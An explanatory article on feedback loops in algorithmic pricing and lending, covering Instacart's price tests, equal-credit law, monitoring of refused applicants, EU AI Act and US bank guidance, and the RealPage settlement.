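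Instacart's best argument for its price tests, quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Instacart ending price test program after backlash*, is that they help retailers see where to lower prices for all customers. The tests can do that, but they can equally show where customers will accept higher prices, and Instacart was advertising higher margins. Faye James (2026) reports in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* that 72% of recent Instacart users surveyed opposed charging people different prices for any reason.

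Instacart said on 22 December 2025 that it was ending its price-testing programme, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). In a statement, the company promised that people shopping for the same items at the same store and time would see the same prices. It denied that the tests had ever used personal data. Retailers can still charge different prices at different stores, and targeted promotions continue.

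None of these accounts shows that anyone retrained a pricing model on the results, so the case is evidence about price experiments and how people react to them, but it doesn't demonstrate a feedback loop.

### What the authorities have done since

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, had already demanded information about Eversight, as Vimal (2025) reports in *FTC launches inquiry into Instacart's AI-led pricing tool*. Instacart agreed the same month to pay $60 million to settle a separate case, which according to the FTC was about "free delivery" claims and undisclosed service fees.

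In March 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Instacart and four other companies about surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to charge people different prices. On 28 October, the FTC (2026) opened a broader study of personalised pricing and ordered nine companies, including Instacart, to explain how they set prices. The companies have 45 days from receiving the orders to respond, so their answers are due in mid-December. The study isn't a finding that any of them broke the law.

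New York has gone furthest in requiring disclosure. Its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect on 10 November 2025. According to MediaPost's *New York AG Questions Instacart Over Pricing*, companies whose algorithms set prices using data that can be linked to a consumer or device must state, "This price was set by an algorithm using your personal data." In January 2026, the state's attorney general wrote to Instacart questioning whether its disclosures were clear and conspicuous enough, according to the law firm Proskauer. Instacart says it complies with the law.

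The required sentence gives shoppers little information they can use. Groundwork Collaborative points out that it doesn't tell them which data the company used, or whether the data raised or lowered the price. The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), published in August, says that where people reasonably assume that everyone pays the same price, a seller should disclose that a price is personalised, on what basis, and from what types of data. The statement is a proposal and wouldn't be legally binding.

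A purely random price test may fall outside all of these rules, because they target personal data. New York's law might still apply if the software uses a shopper's account to keep showing them the same test price, but that depends on how courts read it. Consumer Reports (2025) argued more broadly to the FTC that hiding price differences could be deceptive whatever causes them. The FTC's proposal partly supports this argument, since it treats implying that a personalised price is widely offered as deceptive. A random price isn't widely offered either, but the proposal doesn't discuss random tests.

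Outright bans would probably leave the same gap. If the objection to Instacart's tests is that identical shoppers paid different prices, a ban on using personal data to charge customers different prices doesn't address it. Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* reports that New York's city council approved such a ban in November 2026. The state legislature has passed a similar bill, and as of 19 November the governor was still deciding whether to sign it (Clark, 2026, *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*). Business groups say the bill would stop companies giving some personal discounts, but the attorney general's office disputes this.

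### Lotteries under equal-credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids American lenders from discriminating by race, sex, religion and several other characteristics. Kumar and colleagues describe two kinds of claim under the act. One is disparate treatment, which means explicitly treating people differently on a forbidden basis. A lottery that gives everyone below the cutoff the same chance of a loan doesn't do that, but one that gave Black applicants a higher chance to learn more about them as a group would.

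Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people from each of two groups, then uses a lottery to approve 10% of those just below the cutoff. If that band contains 400 people from the first group and 200 from the second, the lottery approves 40 and 20. Refused applicants from the second group were therefore half as likely to be approved by the lottery. In response to a claim, the lender could argue that business necessity justified the narrow band, since loans to applicants further below the cutoff lose more money. The claimant could then propose a less discriminatory alternative, such as a wider band with smaller loans.

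It is unclear whether federal law still allows disparate-impact claims against lenders. Kumar and colleagues reported in 2022 that courts and regulators generally accepted these claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, although the Supreme Court had never ruled on the question. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases low priority. That November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove disparate impact from Regulation B, the rule that implements the act. A lender planning a trial in late 2026 therefore shouldn't rely on the 2022 consensus. State laws may still allow disparate-impact claims, and the act's ban on disparate treatment remains in force.

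Lenders also have to give refused applicants specific reasons. With a simple lottery, "debts too high relative to income" is true of everyone who lost, but it leaves out the draw. Explaining a refusal is more awkward when an algorithm favours applicants whose predictions are less certain. It might refuse one applicant with an 80% predicted chance of repayment and accept another with the same prediction, because it already has many records of people like the first. That reason has nothing to do with the applicant's finances. The FTC argues that disclosing reasons helps people correct wrong data or change their behaviour, but neither would affect a random draw.

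Randomised interest rates raise a similar problem. Under the FTC's proposal, individual prices for credit are acceptable because they reflect each borrower's risk, but a randomly chosen rate doesn't reflect that risk.

A lender that wants to know whether its trial burdens one group more than another usually can't ask applicants their race or sex. Regulation B allows these questions when the lender is testing its own compliance and answering is voluntary. Kumar and colleagues say lenders rarely use this exception, possibly because they fear the data would help people sue them. Regulators can also supervise a new method directly. In 2017, the CFPB told the online lender Upstart that it didn't intend to take action over its model. In return, Upstart agreed to report on whom it approved and how this affected underserved groups. Critics objected that the CFPB hadn't repeated Upstart's fairness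 analysis itself.

### Designs that shift the burden

| Design | How it protects people | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller trial loans | A default leaves less debt | They reveal less about who would repay a large loan |
| Softer terms for trial borrowers | Repayments are easier to afford | People may repay less reliably on ordinary terms |
| A lottery only near the cutoff | Fewer loans fail | People further down never get a chance |
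| Price tests that only lower prices | Nobody pays more than usual during the test | The seller may raise everyone's price afterwards |
| Disclosure | People can decline or shop elsewhere | People who know about a test may behave differently |

The lender doesn't have to base the cutoff for entering its lottery on its own profits. In the earlier credit-score example, a loan to someone with a 75% chance of repaying loses the lender 11.5 on average but raises the borrower's expected score by 12.5 points. A lender could reasonably include such applicants in a trial and bear the loss itself, while excluding those whose scores would probably fall.

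Softer terms for trial borrowers can create new data problems. If a lender protects these borrowers by reporting their repayments to the credit bureau but not their defaults, other lenders see records with the defaults missing, which is another form of selective labels. Writing off the debt after a default avoids this, but some borrowers may stop paying if they know in advance that the debt will be written off. The lender then has to choose between full disclosure and a realistic test.

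Price cuts are the fairest way to test shoppers, and they have a precedent in lending. In the South African interest-rate experiment, clients whose actual rate differed from the advertised one always got a lower rate. But a seller can also use a discount to discover that it should charge more. If the shop that was stuck at a price of 10 cut its price to 8, it would expect to sell 120 units but would sell only 110. It would learn that customers care less about price than it thought, and raise the price to 15 for everyone. Shoppers in the test would save money for a week or two, then pay the higher price for as long as they kept shopping there.

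## What can be monitored, and what do the rules require?

Lenders usually monitor a model by comparing its predictions with what borrowers did. This comparison covers only the loans they granted, so the results can improve while lenders wrongly refuse more people. Other checks can show where evidence is missing, and a few can supply some of it. The law requires little of this so far. The European Union's rule on feedback loops doesn't apply until December 2027, and US bank guidance on models isn't enforceable. The US settlement with the rent-software company RealPage restricts training data, but for a different reason.

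### An alarm that stays silent and one that fires

Suppose 600 salaried workers and 100 couriers apply to a lender each month, and it lends to all of them. Its model predicts that 6% of the salaried workers and 14% of the couriers will default. The true rates are 6% and 12%, both below the earlier lender's break-even default rate of 15.3%. Then an unlucky run of defaults leads the retrained model to predict 17% for couriers, and the lender stops lending to them.

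| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted default rate on granted loans | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Actual default rate on granted loans | 6.9% | 6.0% |
| New loans to couriers each month | 100 | 0 |

An alarm set to fire when the actual default rate differs from the prediction by more than one point never fires. The model even appears to have become more accurate. But the lender now turns away 88 couriers a month who would have repaid, and forgoes a profit of about 380.

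A different alarm could fire when a group submits at least 50 applications a month but gets no new loans for three months. It would fire three months after the lender stopped lending to couriers. It needs to count new loans rather than new outcomes, because repayments on old two-year loans would keep arriving long after lending stopped.

This second alarm doesn't show whether the refusals are wrong, because it would also fire if 30% of couriers defaulted. The accuracy alarm is still useful, since it would detect a recession that raised defaults among salaried workers from 6% to 9%.

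### Keeping track of what the data leave out

To use a coverage alarm, a lender has to decide which groups to count. Twenty yes-or-no features produce more than a million combinations, most of which would contain no applicants. But if the lender counts a group as broad as all self-employed people, loans to shopkeepers can hide that couriers get none. Grouping applicants by a few important features and bands of predicted risk is probably the best compromise.

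Coverage alarms also miss people who have stopped applying. If couriers hear that the lender always refuses them and their applications fall from 100 a month to 10, the alarm in the example switches off as the loop gets worse. The lender should therefore track applications as well as loans.

A lender should also log how it made each decision: the features as they stood that day, the version of the model, the cutoff, the propensity (the probability of approval), and whether anyone overrode the model. Suppose a lender raises its cutoff from 83% to 85% on 1 July and doesn't record the date. At the end of the year, an analyst sees that half the applicants with a predicted repayment rate of 84% got loans. The analyst might treat this as a lottery with a propensity of 0.5 and count each loan twice. But all those loans date from the first half of the year, so if the economy got worse in July, the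 estimate will be too optimistic. A proper log would show that the propensity was 1 before July and 0 afterwards.

A log can't supply missing outcomes or show how likely an employee was to override the model in a particular case, but overrides are still worth tracking. In *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises American national banks, told banks to review how overridden decisions performed. Banks can do this only for overrides that led to a loan.

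### Comparing loans near the cutoff

A lender can look for signs of wrongful refusals among its riskiest granted loans. Suppose it requires a predicted repayment rate of at least 85%, and it looks at borrowers with predicted rates of 85% to 87%. If 86% of those from group A repay and 93% of those from group B do, the model underestimates repayment by group B near the cutoff. The lender is probably also refusing applicants from group B just below the cutoff who would be profitable.

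Comparing the average repayment rate across all loans in each group would be misleading. If half of group A's borrowers repay at a rate of 86% and half at 98%, while all of group B's repay at 86%, A's average is 6 points higher even though the lender holds both groups to the same standard.

Few loans fall so close to the cutoff, which makes the comparison noisy. With 200 loans from each group, the margin of error on the 7-point gap is about 6 points. The check also provides no information about applicants far below the cutoff, and it can't detect an error that affects both groups equally. Another problem for American lenders is that they generally can't ask applicants about race or sex.

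Differences between loan officers provide evidence about applicants slightly further down the ranking. Suppose a strict officer approves 800 of 1,000 applicants and 48 of those borrowers default, while a lenient officer approves 900 of 1,000 and 58 default. If the two see similar applicants, and the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would, the 100 extra loans led to about ten extra defaults. This 10% default rate is well below break-even, so the strict officer seems to be refusing profitable borrowers.

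However, the margin of error on that 10% is about 20 percentage points, because the estimate depends on a small difference between two noisy totals. Each officer would have to assess about 25,000 applicants to reduce the margin to 4 points. The method also can't detect mistakes that both officers make, and it stops working once a single model makes every decision.

### Finding outcomes elsewhere

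Some refused applicants borrow from another lender, and their repayments may appear in credit bureau records. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 300 of them get similar loans elsewhere, and 270 of those repay. That 90% repayment rate suggests that the lender made mistakes, but it may not hold for the other 700, because the other lenders may have chosen the 300 using information the first lender didn't have. Depending on what the 700 would have done, the repayment rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 27% to 97%.

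The evidence is much stronger if other lenders accepted nearly everyone. If they lent to 290 of the 300 couriers the first lender refused and 261 repaid, the repayment rate for all 300 must be between 87% and 90.3%, which is above break-even. But the loan terms may differ. A borrower who defaulted at 40% interest might have repaid the first lender's loan at 15%. Applicants whom every lender refuses still leave no repayment record.

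The most direct check is a sample of loans that the model doesn't control, such as the random approvals discussed earlier. To use these loans for monitoring, the lender has to keep some of them out of its training data, because a model can look more accurate than it is on cases it has already learned from. BankersOnline's *OCC Credit Scoring Study* describes another version, in which some large lenders briefly approved every applicant but gave low credit limits to those they would normally have refused. This lets lenders see outcomes for all applicants, but for the normally refused group only at low limits. A brief trial also can't detect changes that happen after it ends.

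### Checking whether prices still vary enough

A shop can monitor how much its prices teach it about demand. If it fits a straight line to its weekly sales, the usual error in the estimated slope is roughly

random variation in weekly sales / (standard deviation of the price × √number of weeks).

Suppose a shop's weekly sales vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10 units, and each $1 increase in price reduces sales by 5 units. If the price has a standard deviation of only $0.10 over a year, the standard error of the estimated slope, the change in sales per $1 increase, is about 14, so the data are almost useless for estimating it. If the price's standard deviation is $1, the standard error falls to 1.4. The shop could set an alarm for when the standard error exceeds half the size of the estimated slope.

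This alarm would have missed two of the earlier problems. The airline that reserved too few full-fare seats varied the number widely, but its model left out customers who switch between fares. The two shops whose prices moved together could precisely estimate a slope of 0.3 even though the true effect of one shop's own price was 0.9. A seller should also track how closely its price changes match its rivals'. Price variation is also misleading if a shop raises its prices in busy weeks.

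### Simulating the loop before launch

FairSense is a tool that helps developers look for harmful feedback loops while they are still designing a system, before the loops appear in a lender's data. The developer supplies the design options, a measure of fairness, and a model of how decisions change the population. In the lending example, approvals and refusals each change applicants' credit scores by random amounts, and the developer can try different averages and spreads for those changes.

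The tool then simulates many rounds of decisions for each combination of options. Because chance affects the results, it repeats each simulation until the margin of error is below 5% of the average level of unfairness. If the standard deviation is half the average, that takes about 385 runs. A lender comparing five cutoffs, three possible falls in credit score after a default and three after a refusal would have 45 combinations and need about 17,000 runs.

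Finally, FairSense ranks the options by how much they affect long-term fairness. Suppose the gap in approval rates between two groups varies from 2 to 12 points depending on how much a default lowers a credit score, but only from 5 to 6 points depending on the cutoff. The lender should then find out how much defaults lower scores before it debates the cutoff.

She and her colleagues applied the tool to lending, opioid risk scores and predictive policing. They don't claim that it forecasts what will happen in a particular place, and the ranking can be useful even if the environment model isn't perfectly accurate. But the tool can only explore effects that the developer has included. If the developer forgets to include the effect of higher interest rates on defaults, running the tool more times won't reveal that loop.

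### What a lender can prove without the missing outcomes

*Hidden Tails* examines what someone can certify about a model's worst errors when past decisions have hidden some outcomes. It measures risk by the average loss in the worst part of the population, such as the worst 5%. This might matter to a lender because a model that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about a small group.

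The paper begins with a case in which the records can't show which of two models is better, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help. Adapted to lending, the case involves 200 applicants with identical features. The lender grants 50 loans, of which 25 are repaid. One model predicts that everybody will repay, and another predicts that everybody will default, so each is wrong about 25 of the 50 borrowers. If all 150 refused applicants would have repaid, the first model is wrong about 25 people in total and the second about 175. If all 150 would have defaulted, the numbers are reversed.

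To say more about refused applicants, the lender has to assume a limit on how much they differ from accepted ones. This limit, Γ, is the largest factor by which the two groups' odds of repayment can differ among applicants with the same recorded features. If 90% of the accepted applicants repay, their odds are 9 to 1. With a Γ of 2, the odds for similar refused applicants must be between 4.5 to 1 and 18 to 1.

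| Γ | Possible repayment rate of refused applicants | Certain to be above break-even? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Yes |
| 1.5 | 85.7%–93.1% | Yes |
| 2 | 81.8%–94.7% | No |
| 3 | 75%–96.4% | No |

The paper turns such ranges into upper and lower bounds on a model's worst-case errors, then widens them to allow for limited data. A lender can certify that a model meets a risk limit if the upper bound is below that limit. It can also conclude that one model is safer than another if the first model's upper bound is below the second's lower bound. The guarantee covers all candidate models at once, so the lender can choose among them after seeing the results.

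The records can't establish the right value of Γ, so it must be assumed, and the certificate is only as reliable as that assumption. The method also requires every kind of applicant to have had some chance of getting a loan, which a strict cutoff rules out.

The more practical result is a rule for choosing which missing outcomes to look for first. For each person, the lender multiplies the width of the range of possible repayment chances by how much the outcome would change the model's excess loss (its loss above a chosen threshold), then divides by the cost of finding out. The lender starts with the highest score. If one applicant's repayment chance is between 82% and 95%, another's is between 33% and 67%, and the two outcomes matter equally, the lender should investigate the second applicant first unless that record costs at least about 2.6 times as much.

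In tests that hid known loan repayments, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about excess loss, compared with 16% when they were chosen at random. The researcher could recover these outcomes because they had only been hidden, but a refused loan has no repayment record. A lender could use the ranking to decide which credit bureau records to buy, but loans from other lenders are an imperfect substitute for its own.

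### Does the EU's rule cover periodic retraining?

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act explicitly mentions feedback loops. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, it covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market or put into service". Developers of these systems must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must take appropriate measures against any such loops.

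It isn't clear whether this applies to a lender that retrains its model once a year. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, read the clause as limited to online learning, in which a model updates continuously as data arrive. They argue that loops involving other models may still fall under Article 15(1), which requires an appropriate and consistent level of accuracy. A model retrained every year doesn't clearly fit either category, because each version stays fixed while the lender uses it, but the next version learns from the decisions made with it.

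Article 10 seems a firmer basis for covering periodic retraining. It requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for harmful biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", according to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page. This requirement applies whether or not a system learns continuously. Developers must also identify data gaps that prevent compliance and use data that are sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A data set of only granted loans has an obvious gap if the lender will use the model to assess all applicants. But the article doesn't specify whether statistical correction is enough or whether the lender has to collect new outcomes.

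Retraining may also count as a "substantial modification", which can trigger new compliance obligations. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper that had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, treats routine retraining as an unclear case. Its example is a hiring model whose performance for different demographic groups changes slightly when an employer retrains it on the latest 12 months of applications. Whether this counts as a substantial modification depends largely on whether the system's original assessment anticipated such changes. Developers can therefore partly control how often they must repeat the assessment by describing planned updates broadly at the start.

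CERRE also points out that updating one system can cause problems in others that nobody has changed. In its hospital example, one company recalibrates a patient risk score, and another company's warning system, which uses that score, becomes less reliable. The same could happen if a credit bureau updated a score that many lenders' models use. Each lender's monitoring might detect the change among the loans it granted, but not among the people it had started to refuse.

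### Which credit models are covered, and when

The Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk (DLA Piper, 2026). The European Commission published draft guidelines on this classification in May 2026. According to the law firm William Fry, the draft covers scoring models for consumer loans and mortgages, but not systems used only for functions such as pricing. Most of the shop and airline systems in the earlier examples would therefore probably fall outside the high-risk rules. A system that only set interest rates for borrowers a lender had already approved might also fall outside them, even though the interest rate can cause the defaults that the model predicts.

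It is also unclear whether the Act covers simple logistic regression, the most common kind of credit model. Poretschkin (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, explains that the Act applies only to systems that can "infer" how to produce their outputs, but doesn't define how much they must learn from data. In a simple logistic regression, people choose the form of the equation and use the data only to set its coefficients. The Commission's non-binding guidelines on the definition of AI can be read as excluding such models, though Poretschkin finds the passage confusing and thinks the opposite reading is also possible. Decision trees also get their structure from the data, so they are much more likely to be covered. Two lenders with the same feedback loop could therefore have different legal duties because they use different types of model.

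None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed the start date for credit scoring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The feedback-loop rule has therefore not been enforced, and no lender has had to show that it complies.

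The delay could also exempt some existing models for much longer. The Act will cover most systems in use before the start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If regulators decide that ordinary retraining isn't a significant design change, a private lender could launch a model in November 2027 and keep retraining it on its own decisions without having to follow the new rules.

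### What American bank regulators now expect

On 17 April 2026, the three main US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes good practice as comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, monitoring the model as clients and markets change, and considering adjustments if it performs worse than expected. The guidance covers ordinary statistical credit models but not generative AI or AI agents.

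The guidance's sections on validation and monitoring do not specifically address refused applicants or feedback loops. A bank could follow them by comparing predictions with outcomes only on the loans it granted, and so miss the couriers in the earlier example. But the guidance also treats data constraints as a source of risk and encourages banks to identify a model's limitations, which gives a careful bank reason to look further.

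Banks don't have to follow it, however, and OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms that regulators won't criticise them for not doing so. Regulators can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The same bulletin withdrew the OCC's 1997 advice on credit scoring, which came closer to describing a loop. As one response to a scoring model's deteriorating performance, the OCC suggested that the bank review how its lending strategies had affected the model. Examiners had also found banks using models on kinds of applicants that the models had not been developed or tested for. The OCC said in April 2026 that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, which could lead to more specific advice.

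Regulators can punish unfair lending without showing that a feedback loop caused it. City National Bank, for example, had to pay more than $31 million over discrimination against Black and Latino people. Such cases are evidence that regulators enforce equal-credit law, but not that anyone checks how lenders' past decisions affect their training data.

### The RealPage settlement puts an age limit on training data

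RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department had accused it of helping competing landlords coordinate their rents by pooling private information. In November 2025, the department announced a proposed settlement that would bar the software from using competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. RealPage could still train its models on private lease data at least 12 months old, but the models couldn't estimate local effects for areas smaller than a state. RealPage didn't admit wrongdoing, and a court-appointed monitor would check that it complied with the terms.

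The age limit is meant to protect competition, but it would also slow any feedback loop that runs through private leases. Suppose the software overestimates what tenants will pay by 4%, landlords follow its advice, and the loop gain is 1.1. If RealPage retrained its model every month on the latest leases, the error would reach about 12.6% after a year. With a 12-month delay, it would reach only 4.4%.

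If the gain is below one, the delay makes errors fade more slowly. With a gain of 0.5, monthly retraining would reduce the 4% error to almost nothing within a year, but with the delay it would still be 2%. Old data limit how quickly a loop can amplify a mistake and how quickly new evidence can correct one. The delay doesn't apply to publicly advertised rents, which could still carry an error back into the model sooner. The monitor checks compliance with the settlement, which doesn't require anyone to measure the loop gain.
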